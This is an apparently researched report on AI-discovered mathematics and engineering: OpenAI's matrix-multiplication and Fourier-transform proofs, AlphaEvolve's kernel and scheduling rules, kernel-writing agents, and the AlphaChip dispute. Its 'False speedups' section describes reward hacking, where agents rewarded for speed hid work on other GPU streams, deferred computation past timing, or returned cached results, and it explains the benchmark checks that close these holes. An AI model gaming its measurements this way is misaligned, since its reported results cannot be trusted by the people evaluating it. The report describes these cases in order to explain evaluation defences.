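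OpenAI's AI proved that the merger works after all if one repeats the calculation many times, because the loss per repetition shrinks towards zero. With q = 3, Strassen's old calculation then gives

ω ≤ 3 log 4 / log 6 ≈ 2.321,

which is lower than anything the laser method achieved in the following four decades.

To get from there to 9/4, the proof uses polynomials. A polynomial of length a has a coefficients, so 3 + 2z has length 2. Multiplying polynomials of lengths a and b term by term takes ab multiplications. But the product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, and it can be found with that many multiplications by evaluating both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplying the values at each point and reconstructing the product from the results. The proof extracts matrix products from polynomial products computed this way, which take fewer multiplications.

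Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a short version of the argument. They define a number P(a, b) that measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a product of polynomials of lengths a and b. It has three properties:

- P(1, b) = b, and swapping a and b changes nothing.
- If a stays fixed, each extra coefficient in the other polynomial adds no more than the one before it.
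- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3P(a, a), because one long product can do the work of three short ones.

By the last property, lengthening one polynomial from a to 4a − 1 coefficients adds at least 2P(a, a), an average of about (2/3)P(a, a)/a for each of the roughly 3a new coefficients. The gains never increase, so the first new coefficient adds at least this average. Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient therefore adds at least about (4/3)P(a, a)/a, so P(a, a) grows at least as fast as a^(4/3).

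A product of two polynomials of length a takes only 2a − 1 multiplications, which limits how much matrix multiplication it can contain. Doğan and colleagues show that P(a, a) is at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, this upper bound stays above a^(4/3) only if 3/ω is at least 4/3, which means that ω is at most 9/4.

### How quickly outsiders rebuilt it

OpenAI's 13-page proof shows that fast methods exist but does not construct one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Outside mathematicians supplied explicit methods within a month.

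*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm three weeks after the release. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave another that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

Pass's construction begins with a trick for multiplying one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c+1₎, using only c multiplications. He forms the differences Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁ and multiplies each by A. When he shifts the results and adds them, the middle terms cancel:

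AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)AE_c = AP₁ − z^c AP₍c+1₎.

If c is large enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so he can read off AP₁. He can then get AP₂ from the known difference AE₁ = AP₁ − zAP₂, and so on.

This saves one multiplication, but each Eⱼ is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the benefit. The net gain comes from the gap between AP₁ and z^c AP₍c+1₎. Pass fits the middle coefficients of another product into it without making the Eⱼ any longer, so c multiplications now give c + 2 results. He then applies the trick to polynomials in many variables and repeats it over many rounds. With enough variables and rounds, this gives any exponent above

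(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 the formula gives about 2.367, which is below the laser method's record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the formula's value approaches 9/4.

OpenAI's October proof covered complex numbers, and other mathematicians extended it. Houxi Lü adapted its key step to arithmetic of every characteristic, which includes arithmetic modulo 2, and Uznański derived bounds for rectangular matrices. Sixteen days after the release, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) built on Uznański's work and proved both the square and the rectangular bounds for every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). Multiplying an n by √n matrix by a √n by n matrix therefore takes about n² operations, roughly the number of entries in the result. The paper also proved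 that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Dupont and colleagues | ω < 2.371177 |
| 24 September (manuscript) | OpenAI | ω < 2.258 |
| 2 October (manuscript) | OpenAI | ω ≤ 9/4 for complex numbers |
| 6 October | Zadeh | ω < 2.37115924 with the laser method |
| 22 October | Amanov and colleagues | ω ≤ 9/4 for every field, and rectangular bounds |
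| 27 October | Shpilka | An explicit algorithm |
| 30 October | Pass | An explicit algorithm in whole-number arithmetic |
| 9 November | Doğan and colleagues | A simplified proof, with their own computer check |
| 24 November | OpenAI | ω = 9/4 |

### The proof that nothing is faster

The barrier Amanov and colleagues found applies to one kind of proof, so a different approach might still have achieved an exponent below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can. It also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used.

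Maier outlines a proof by contradiction. Suppose a method beat 9/4 by some fixed margin. One could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate proof shows that these networks have a minimum size, and enough rounds of shrinking would take them below it, so the supposed method cannot exist. The value 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which a tensor has a "price" that behaves like a distance. The three indices of a matrix product form a triangle, and the critical case has three equal arms that meet at a point.

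In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says the lower bound shocked him more than the exact value. He had not expected any proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

OpenAI had the result checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The check covers the statement that ω equals 9/4 over every field, for programs that add, subtract and multiply, counting each operation as one step. It also covers rectangular matrices, but not division or the explicit bound n^(9/4)/2. Strassen proved in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent for real or complex numbers.

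At practical sizes, the lower bound does not rule out schemes far better than those in use today. For 4 by 4 matrices it requires only 12 multiplications, so a scheme with 47 may still exist. For n by n matrices, it exceeds 2.5n² only when n is above 625. For n = 10,000 it requires 500 million multiplications, while the ordinary method uses a trillion.

### Galactic algorithms

The exponent ω describes only how the number of operations grows with the matrix size n. A method with exponent 2.25 may take c × n^2.25 operations, where c is a constant that ω ignores. If c is enormous, the method is faster only on matrices too large ever to occur. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms, and Pass calls his own method galactic. His exponent gets close to 9/4 only with many variables and many rounds, which make the constant enormous.

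A short calculation shows how large the matrices would have to be. Counting the ordinary method as n³ operations, the new one is faster if

c × n^2.25 < n³, or n > c^(4/3).

If c were a billion (an illustrative figure), the new method would be faster only when n exceeded 10¹², or a trillion rows. A single matrix of that size has 10²⁴ entries, two trillion times the number of parameters in a 500-billion-parameter model.

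The weight matrices of large language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. For n = 10,000, the new method would use fewer operations than the ordinary one only if c were below 1,000, and fewer than Strassen's scheme, counted as n^2.8074 operations, only if c were below about 170. Even then, it would have the same problems with memory traffic and rounding as Strassen's.

Anyone can read the 9/4 proofs, but they give a follower no extra computing power because the algorithms are galactic. Most recent AI-discovered algorithms, though not all, appear to be galactic too, according to vitalik.eth (2026) in *What AI math is like*.

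### The Fourier transform

OpenAI's two releases also changed what mathematicians know about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965, computers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about N log N operations for N samples. A proof in the October release shows that about N (log N)^0.9999999999999 operations are enough, and Aaronson adds "give or take some 9's". For a million samples, that reduces the number of operations by less than one part in a billion, even ignoring constant factors. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster in a "VERY theoretical sense". A similar result for multiplying integers concerns numbers far longer than those AI chips work with.

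The November release determined the minimum number of steps a linear circuit needs to compute a Fourier transform of size N, where each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. It grows roughly as N√(log N), which means that circuits can bring the exponent of log N as close to ½ as one likes but never below it. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains both the faster method and the proof of the lower bound. The method processes many inputs together, using a polynomial of fairly low degree that gives almost all the results exactly, and then corrects the rest. The lower bound uses the same theory as the matrix result. The Lean check covers both parts of the proof, and a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it on a personal computer within a day.

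For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is roughly 20, and its square root is about 4.5. The new method could therefore save at most a factor of four to five before constant factors, which OpenAI does not give explicitly. The theoretical model also ignores the time spent moving data, which accounts for most of the running time of real FFT programs.

The Fourier transform matters little for most large language models, since standard transformers do not use it. Some models for long sequences do, because it speeds up convolutions, which combine each item with many earlier ones. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) found in *FlashFFTConv* that the FFT was a major bottleneck in such models because it used GPUs poorly. They fitted the calculation to the chip's matrix units, which made convolutions up to 7.93 times as fast as in PyTorch and whole models up to 4.4 times as fast. That gain exceeds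 the new method's theoretical limit at a million samples, and it required no improvement in the exponent.

### Could the ideas become practical?

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results. But he has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, some of what they did with those ideas would have practical value. Strassen's scheme is a precedent, since it began as a theoretical result and now appears in experimental GPU kernels. Pass's packing trick is also simple enough that a search program such as AlphaEvolve could start from it and look for a version that works at small sizes.

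However, the trick must be repeated many times before its savings outweigh the length it adds to the polynomials. With polynomials of length 3 and c = 9, it produces 11 results from 9 multiplications, but the encoded polynomials have four coefficients instead of three. The trick also relies on a symbolic quantity ε that tends to zero, and its decoding step divides by ε. Pass removes ε exactly by repeating the calculation for several values and combining the results, which takes extra multiplications. Using a small number for ε instead would magnify rounding errors, a serious problem on chips that compute with 8 or 4 bits.

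No one appears to have published a scheme based on the 9/4 proofs for matrices of practical size, or tested one on an AI chip. Follow-up work in October and November simplified the proof, extended it to other number systems and matrix shapes, and made it explicit, but was aimed at the exponent rather than the constant factor.

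## Faster kernels and data-centre scheduling

A lab can speed up matrix multiplication without doing fewer multiplications, by reducing the time its chips spend waiting for data. AlphaEvolve did this for a kernel used to train Gemini, and it also improved the rule Google uses to assign jobs to machines. Google uses both discoveries in production. Meta, Nvidia, Google and several academic groups have since published AI agents that write kernels, with reported speedups of up to almost 20-fold. Many of the largest speedups come from comparisons with slow code, and some early ones came from flaws in testing.

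### Tiling

The fast memory on an AI chip is too small for large matrices, so a kernel cuts them into blocks called tiles. It loads a few tiles, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total and moves on to the next ones. Tile size determines how often the kernel fetches the same number from the chip's main memory.

Suppose a kernel multiplies two n by n matrices of 16-bit numbers and computes the result in t by t tiles. For each tile, it reads t rows of the first matrix and t columns of the second, a total of 2tn numbers. The result has (n/t)² tiles, so the kernel reads 2n³/t numbers, or 4n³/t bytes. It performs 2n³ operations, which is t/2 per byte read.

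For n = 8,192, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds at an H100's peak speed. Without tiling (t = 1), the chip would spend about 660 milliseconds reading data. Tiles with 128 rows cut the reading time to 5.1 milliseconds. With 1,024 rows it falls to 0.64 milliseconds, and the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. (Real kernels can manage with smaller tiles than this because the chip's cores share some of the data through a cache.)

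A tile can be too big, since it has to fit in the fast memory along with everything else the kernel needs. Big tiles can also waste work. A matrix with 1,100 rows takes two tiles of 1,024 rows, and 93% of the second tile is padding. Tiles need not be square, so an engineer has three dimensions to choose. According to Google DeepMind, a good choice also depends on the shapes that suit the chip's matrix unit, the memory needs of neighbouring operations, any extra operations merged into the kernel, and details of the compiler.

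### AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini

Engineers usually choose tiles in one of two ways. They can use an autotuner, which times many options on the chip and keeps the fastest, but it must run again whenever the matrices change shape, and this interrupts research. Or an expert can write a rule that picks tiles for any shape, which is convenient to use but can take months to develop.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to write a rule of the second kind for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. The researchers collected real input shapes from the kernel's users. Half of these shapes guided the search, which scored each candidate rule by the kernel's running time on actual TPUs. The researchers used the other half to test whether the finished rule worked on shapes the search had not used. AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling, not the mathematical operation, so the researchers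 did not have to worry about a kernel that was fast but gave wrong results.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of months.

The 23% kernel speedup and 1% saving in training time give a rough estimate of f, the kernel's share of the original training time. By Amdahl's law, the saving is f(1 − 1/s), where s is the speedup factor. With s = 1.23, f is 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. If "23% speedup" instead means 23% less time, f is about 4.3%. Because the 1% saving is rounded, its true value could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, which puts f between about 2% and 8%.

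Matrix products take up most of a large model's training time, so this kernel must be only one of several that compute them. Similar gains in the others would save far more than 1%, but those kernels may already be closer to the chip's limits. The white paper gives no figures for them.

### Attention on GPUs

AlphaEvolve also sped up attention in a transformer that Google runs for users on GPUs. The model relies on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel that computes attention tile by tile. Google's XLA compiler turns the kernel and the code around it into chip instructions in several stages. The researchers let AlphaEvolve edit the compiler's intermediate code directly, even though that code exists mainly for debugging and the compiler had already optimized it heavily.

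The attention kernel became 32% faster for the configuration Google DeepMind chose, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster, so the combined speedup must be between 15% and 32%. The speedup of the whole model depends on the share of its running time spent on attention, which Google DeepMind does not report.

Unlike changes to the tiling rule, edits to compiler code can make a kernel's results wrong, so the researchers compared each edited version's output with the original's on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare cases, so human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

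### A scheduling rule in four terms

A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of one resource while others remain free. For example, a machine with no free processor cores cannot take another job even if half its memory is empty. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, first finds the machines that could run a waiting job and then ranks them. AlphaEvolve improved the ranking, and the white paper prints the new function in full. Let c be the number of cores the job needs divided by the number free on the machine, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The score is then

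−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other goals. The first two terms favour machines with a lot of free capacity. The last two add up to 2 if c and m are equal and more if they differ, so a machine loses points if the job would use up one of its resources much faster than the other.

As an illustration, suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory:

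| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| B | 5 cores, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 | 1 core, 48 GB |
| C | 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

Machine C ranks first. Machine B ranks last because the job would leave it with 48 GB of free memory but only one free core to use it.

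AlphaEvolve tested its candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. The best rule also beat the existing one on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google then deployed it across its whole fleet. Measurements after deployment showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. Google DeepMind preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to do the ranking. AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do.

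The rule balances processor cores against memory and does not cover AI chips, so the 0.7% figure does not mean that Google can train 0.7% more AI.

A competitor can copy the function quickly but may gain nothing from it. The 0.7% is an improvement over Google's previous rule, and the white paper describes the new one as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. If a company's jobs need cores and memory in the same proportion as its machines supply them, it has little stranded capacity to recover. An AI lab that mostly runs large training jobs needs to free thousands of chips at the same time, which the formula does not address.

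To test whether the rule helps, the competitor would need a simulator and records of its own jobs, which it could also use to search for its own rule. The paper may help the competitor most by showing that Google's scheduler could still be improved and that four simple terms were enough to do it.

### Kernel-writing agents elsewhere

AlphaEvolve is now one of many systems that optimize low-level code. Most run a similar loop of edits and tests, and time each kernel on the actual chip.

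Meta built such an agent for the models that choose advertisements. The models run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own MTIA chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one of these platforms. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent cuts this to hours and produces kernels 1.2 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's. In one case, PyTorch ran a one-dimensional convolution as five kernels, three of which only rearranged data in memory. The agent's version used two kernels and took less than half the time on an H100.

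Google has an agent that writes kernels for its own TPUs. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it on 50 tasks from *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with code from the XLA compiler. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made 100 independent attempts at each task without feedback, it produced working kernels for 10 tasks. With feedback and five parallel searches, it solved all 50.

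People outside Google can write kernels for its chips too. *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs* (Hong, 2026) describes how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, automatically built a TPU version of its agent, Autocomp, from public documentation.

*CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's B200, starting from each problem's PyTorch definition without seeing any existing kernels. In November 2026 the system ranked first on three leaderboards of the public benchmark SOL-ExecBench. Dumoulin published the code and the kernels.

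*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip designer Arm, tested agents on 99 kernels for ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

| Source | Hardware | Compared with | Speed relative to that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KernelEvolve* | Nvidia H100 | PyTorch's usual convolution | 2.30× |
| *KernelEvolve* | Nvidia H100 | A faster PyTorch workaround | 1.62× |
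| Wang and colleagues | TPU v6e | Compiler output, 50 tasks | 1.62× |
| Wang and colleagues | TPU v6e | Human-written kernels, 8 tasks | 1.15× |
| Hong | TPU | Plain JAX code | Up to 4.37× |
| Hong | TPU | Production kernels | Up to 1.41× |
| Dumoulin | Nvidia B200 | The benchmark's reference code, 209 problems | 4.40× |
| Huang and colleagues | Amazon Graviton3 | Compiler output | 2.4× to 19.8× |
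| Huang and colleagues | Amazon Graviton3 | ncnn, a general-purpose library | Up to 2.74× |
| Huang and colleagues | Amazon Graviton3 | Arm's hand-tuned kernels, 6 tasks | Up to 0.70× |

The speedup shrinks as the competing code gets better. On the Graviton3, the best agent easily beat the compiler and a general-purpose library but reached only 70% of the speed of kernels tuned by Arm's experts. Leading AI labs employ such experts, so the last row is probably a better guide to what they can gain than the rows above it. Nvidia chose a similarly difficult test for its own agent. *AVO* (2026) describes how the agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, optimized attention kernels for the B200. The baselines were Nvidia's closed-source kernel and FlashAttention-4, the latest open-source one.

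Averages can also hide how many kernels improved. Wang and colleagues count any kernel that is slower than the compiler's as equally fast, since a user could keep the compiler's version. Only 34 of their 50 kernels were faster, and those 34 ran about twice as fast on average.

The speedup from a single kernel shrinks again when measured across a whole model. When Huang and colleagues ran two language models with agent-written kernels, the models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

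Testing the kernels can take more effort than writing them. Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited the search. Google's DuoDiscover addresses this by having its agents build quick, approximate tests, called yardsticks, alongside the designs.

In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) extended DuoDiscover to prefetchers, the processor hardware that fetches data before a program needs it. A full simulation of one design took more than a day, while a yardstick took between a second and 34 minutes. In 13 days the agents screened about 19,800 designs with yardsticks, ran a medium-length test on 1,521 and simulated only 22 in full. In simulation, the agents' best design let the processor complete 9.2% more instructions per cycle than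 the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the best human design.

### False speedups

An agent rewarded for short running times may find ways to shorten the measured time without doing the work faster. *CUDA-L1* (2025) documents several cases from training a model to write GPU code. The training used KernelBench, a benchmark that timed work on the GPU's main stream, its default queue of tasks. A GPU can also run other streams at the same time. If a program moves its calculation to another stream, the main stream finishes almost at once and the clock stops while the GPU is still working.

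Another trick also passed the correctness test. The program returned an object that looked like a finished result, but it did the calculation only when the benchmark checked the answer, after timing had ended. Other programs stored earlier results and returned those. The researchers added checks that the output was an ordinary block of numbers with memory already allocated to it.

A speedup can also be misleading even when the agent hasn't used a trick. PyTorch can multiply 32-bit matrices at full precision or in TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits and runs much faster on Nvidia's matrix units. A kernel with reduced precision may beat full-precision PyTorch even if its design is no better. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) therefore compares kernels with PyTorch in TF32 and checks them on four kinds of hidden inputs. Two language models then check the winning kernels' code for any remaining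 tricks.

Later systems include protections. Wang and colleagues fix the tests before the search begins, so the agent cannot change them. Huang and colleagues hide the sizes of the test inputs and reject programs that use more than one processor core. Precision remains a weak point. The tests in *MaxKernel* accept relative errors of 1% for most tasks and up to 10% for some, so a kernel can pass even if it is less accurate than the code it replaces.

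Google's scheduling result is harder to dismiss because the company measured it across its data centres after the change. A program that only appeared faster because some of its work went untimed would not have freed any machines.

### Which gains survive a move

A kernel can lose its advantage when the shape of its input changes, even on the chip it was written for. *KernelEvolve* gives timings for the convolution kernel on an H100 with 16-bit numbers. The agent optimized the kernel for the shapes that Meta's advertising models use, and the researchers then tried three others. The four numbers in each shape are the batch size, input channels, output channels and sequence length.

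| Input shape | Speed relative to PyTorch's usual convolution | Speed relative to the faster workaround |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 × 96 × 96 × 200 (used by Meta) | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| 32 × 64 × 64 × 512 | 2.19× | 1.41× |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1024 | 1.32× | 0.91× |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1024 | 0.63× | 0.49× |

On the last shape, the new kernel took twice as long as the workaround. Meta avoids such losses by using a generated kernel only where it has proved faster and the standard library everywhere else. A competitor that copied the kernel could do the same, but it would gain nothing on shapes like the last two if it already used the workaround. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule is more robust, as it worked on shapes outside the search, though those shapes still came from Google's own users.

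Moving a kernel to another chip is harder. Meta's agent wrote separate convolution kernels for five chips. They ran 1.62 times as fast as the faster workaround on Nvidia's H100, 1.35 times on its older A100, 1.25 and 1.06 times on two AMD chips, and 4.71 times on Meta's MTIA v3. These figures show that the agent can be useful on many chips, but they don't show whether a single kernel can. The team writes that optimizations for one platform may not transfer to another, and that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes existing optimizations obsolete. A leaked or published kernel would therefore lose much of its value within a year or two.

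Agents do not always make good use of new hardware features. Huang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.6-luna, one of the weaker models in their study, access to progressively newer instruction sets on the same processor. With only the oldest set, its kernels ran at 1.11 times the speed of the reference code. Adding a newer set lowered this to 0.95, and adding a third raised it to 1.10. On an Apple M4, whose newest instructions add up products directly in two-dimensional tiles, the agents' kernels were far slower than expert-written ones.

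The MTIA result is compatible with this, even though language models had not seen that chip's design in training. Meta gave its agent internal documentation, and the existing software for MTIA was less mature than Nvidia's, which made it easier to beat. An agent with good documentation can apparently write useful kernels for an unfamiliar chip, but matching the chip's best human programmers is much harder.

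There seems to be little evidence on whether such gains last when the compiler changes. AlphaEvolve's attention result is probably the most fragile, because it consists of edits to one compiler's output. A new version of the compiler may produce different code, and someone would then have to repeat the search or build the improvements into the compiler.

A follower with different chips or models may therefore get more from running its own agent than from copying a leader's kernels. It does not need the leader's AI model to do this. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored highest on two of the four collections of kernels, ahead of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

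Companies with less polished code also have more to gain. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers with AlphaEvolve, according to Google DeepMind, while the new tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In a more direct comparison, on the eight production kernels in *MaxKernel*, the agent's versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the plain reference code but only 1.15 times as fast as human-written kernels. If such kernels took up 20% of training time, the agent would cut total training time by 11% at a lab that still used the reference code and by less than 3% at one whose engineers had already written their own.

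## Chip layouts and circuits designed by AI

AI systems help design new chips as well as improve the kernels that run on existing ones. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange parts of several generations of TPU. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, contain nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. Google released AlphaChip's code in 2022, but in the main outside test, an older search method and a commercial tool usually produced layouts with shorter wires than AlphaChip did.

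### What a good layout saves

A chip such as a TPU consists of dozens of blocks, for instance memory controllers and arithmetic units. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are mostly memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. In floorplanning, engineers decide where the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. *DiversePlace* (2026) notes that macro positions strongly constrain these later steps.

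Signals take longer to cross long wires, and the chip uses more power each time a signal changes. If the slowest signals arrive late, the chip has to run at a lower clock speed. Wires can also become so crowded that the software can't fit them all, and the block has to be larger. Smaller blocks make smaller chips, and a factory can cut more of those from each silicon wafer.

Commercial design software may take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, so engineers can't fully test every idea. They get a quick estimate of wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the points a wire must connect and adding its width to its height. For points at (2, 3), (7, 5) and (4, 9), the rectangle is 5 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 11. Moving the last point to (4, 6) lowers it to 8.

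### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated floorplanning as a game on a grid. The program, which Google later named AlphaChip, works through one block as follows:

1. It sorts the macros, largest first.
2. A neural network gives each free grid cell a probability for the next macro, and the program rules out cells that would become too crowded.
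3. The program picks a cell, places the macro there and moves on to the next one.
4. After the last macro, a simpler method places the standard cells in clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
5. The program scores the finished layout.

The score, in which higher is better, is

−(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density).

All three terms in AlphaChip's reward are quick estimates. AlphaChip gets a reward only after the final move, so it needs many attempts to learn which early moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes this and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

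AlphaChip represents the block as a graph, with macros and clusters as nodes and wires as edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers for its type, size, position and connections. In each round, the network computes new numbers for every edge from the two nodes it joins, then for every node from the average of its edges. After several rounds, a macro's numbers also reflect the parts around it. The same calculation works on any graph, so the network can apply what it learned on one block to another.

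Learning from earlier blocks is called pre-training. Google's researchers trained the network for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks and then for up to six hours on each new block. They compared the results on five blocks with human engineers' layouts for the previous TPU. AlphaChip's layouts had 2% to 6% shorter wires on three blocks and 0.3% longer wires on the other two. They used less power on three blocks and slightly more on two. The slowest signal missed its deadline by less on all five.

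The researchers also tested RePlAce, an academic program that runs in under an hour on one processor. Its layouts had shorter wires than AlphaChip's on three of the five blocks, but three of its layouts broke limits on timing or congestion. The researchers did not turn on RePlAce's option for improving timing.

### Google's figures by TPU generation

Google has since used AlphaChip on more blocks in each new generation of chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives the number of blocks and the date of each tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* gives how much shorter the wires were on average than in human experts' layouts, but only for two of the three chips.

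| TPU | Tape-out | Blocks laid out by AlphaChip | Wire length saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | September 2021 | 15 | Not given |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, its general-purpose processor for data centres.

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much the shorter wires speed up AI training. In an outside test on one 12-nanometre design, a commercial tool's layout had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's and used 5% less power. At the same ratio, 6.2% less wire would save about 1% of the power in the affected blocks, though this is only a rough guide because the two layouts also differed in other ways. Trillium has 4.7 times the peak speed of v5e, according to AIwire (2024), so layout can explain very little of the progress between those generations.

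### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders cannot examine the TPU blocks, so they have tested AlphaChip on other designs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), from the University of California, San Diego, compared it with human experts and with simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout and sometimes keeps ones that make it worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. Annealing and the human experts generally did better than AlphaChip.

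Another team at Google had also found that annealing could outperform AlphaChip. In 2022 a Google committee declined to publish that team's study because it judged that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Igor Markov, a co-author of the study, later wrote a critique that reviewed it together with the *Nature* paper and the San Diego test. He posted the critique in June 2023 and published it in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. Markov accused AlphaChip's creators of cherry-picking results and suggested that test data had probably leaked into the training, both of which they deny.

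*Nature* added an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second round of peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who co-wrote the paper, report that the editor told them "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov wrote that the major concerns remained unaddressed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The article also reports that an outside expert retracted a *Nature* commentary that had praised the work.

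*That Chip Has Sailed* makes four main objections to the San Diego test:

- It used no pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go.
- It gathered experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, and trained on 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early on at least four designs.
- Its designs used older 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below.

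Goldie and colleagues also describe a test that Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, ahead of human experts. It beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google has not named the tools, because their licences forbid public comparisons.

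Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and her co-authors created AlphaChip, Markov worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce. Repeating the test in a way that addresses the objections would therefore be more useful than arguing about motives.

Cheng and colleagues carried out such a repeat for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They used the pre-trained model Google released in 2024 and doubled the recommended length of training. They also raised the number of parallel processes to 256 and added 7-nanometre designs, but kept 8 GPUs, citing earlier advice from Google's researchers that this was enough.

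| Test | Designs | Pre-training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's *Nature* paper, 2021 | 5 TPU blocks | On 20 TPU blocks | AlphaChip equal to or better than humans on most measures |
| San Diego, 2023 | Public and commercial designs, 45 and 12 nm | None | Annealing and humans generally better |
| San Diego, 2025 | The same kinds of design, plus 7 nm | Google's model, and the team's own for some designs | Annealing, humans and a commercial tool generally better |

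The main comparison covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes, for nine cases in all. Annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, though AlphaChip's timing was better in most. A commercial tool from Cadence produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases.

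The results for the four-core BlackParrot processor in a 7-nanometre process show how much computing each method used. Annealing also had better timing than AlphaChip here. The timing column adds up how late signals arrive, so lower is better.

| Method | Wire length | Total lateness | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours on 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads |
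| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours on 80 threads |
| RePlAce | 6.7 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes on 1 thread |
| Cadence's tool | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes on 8 threads |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

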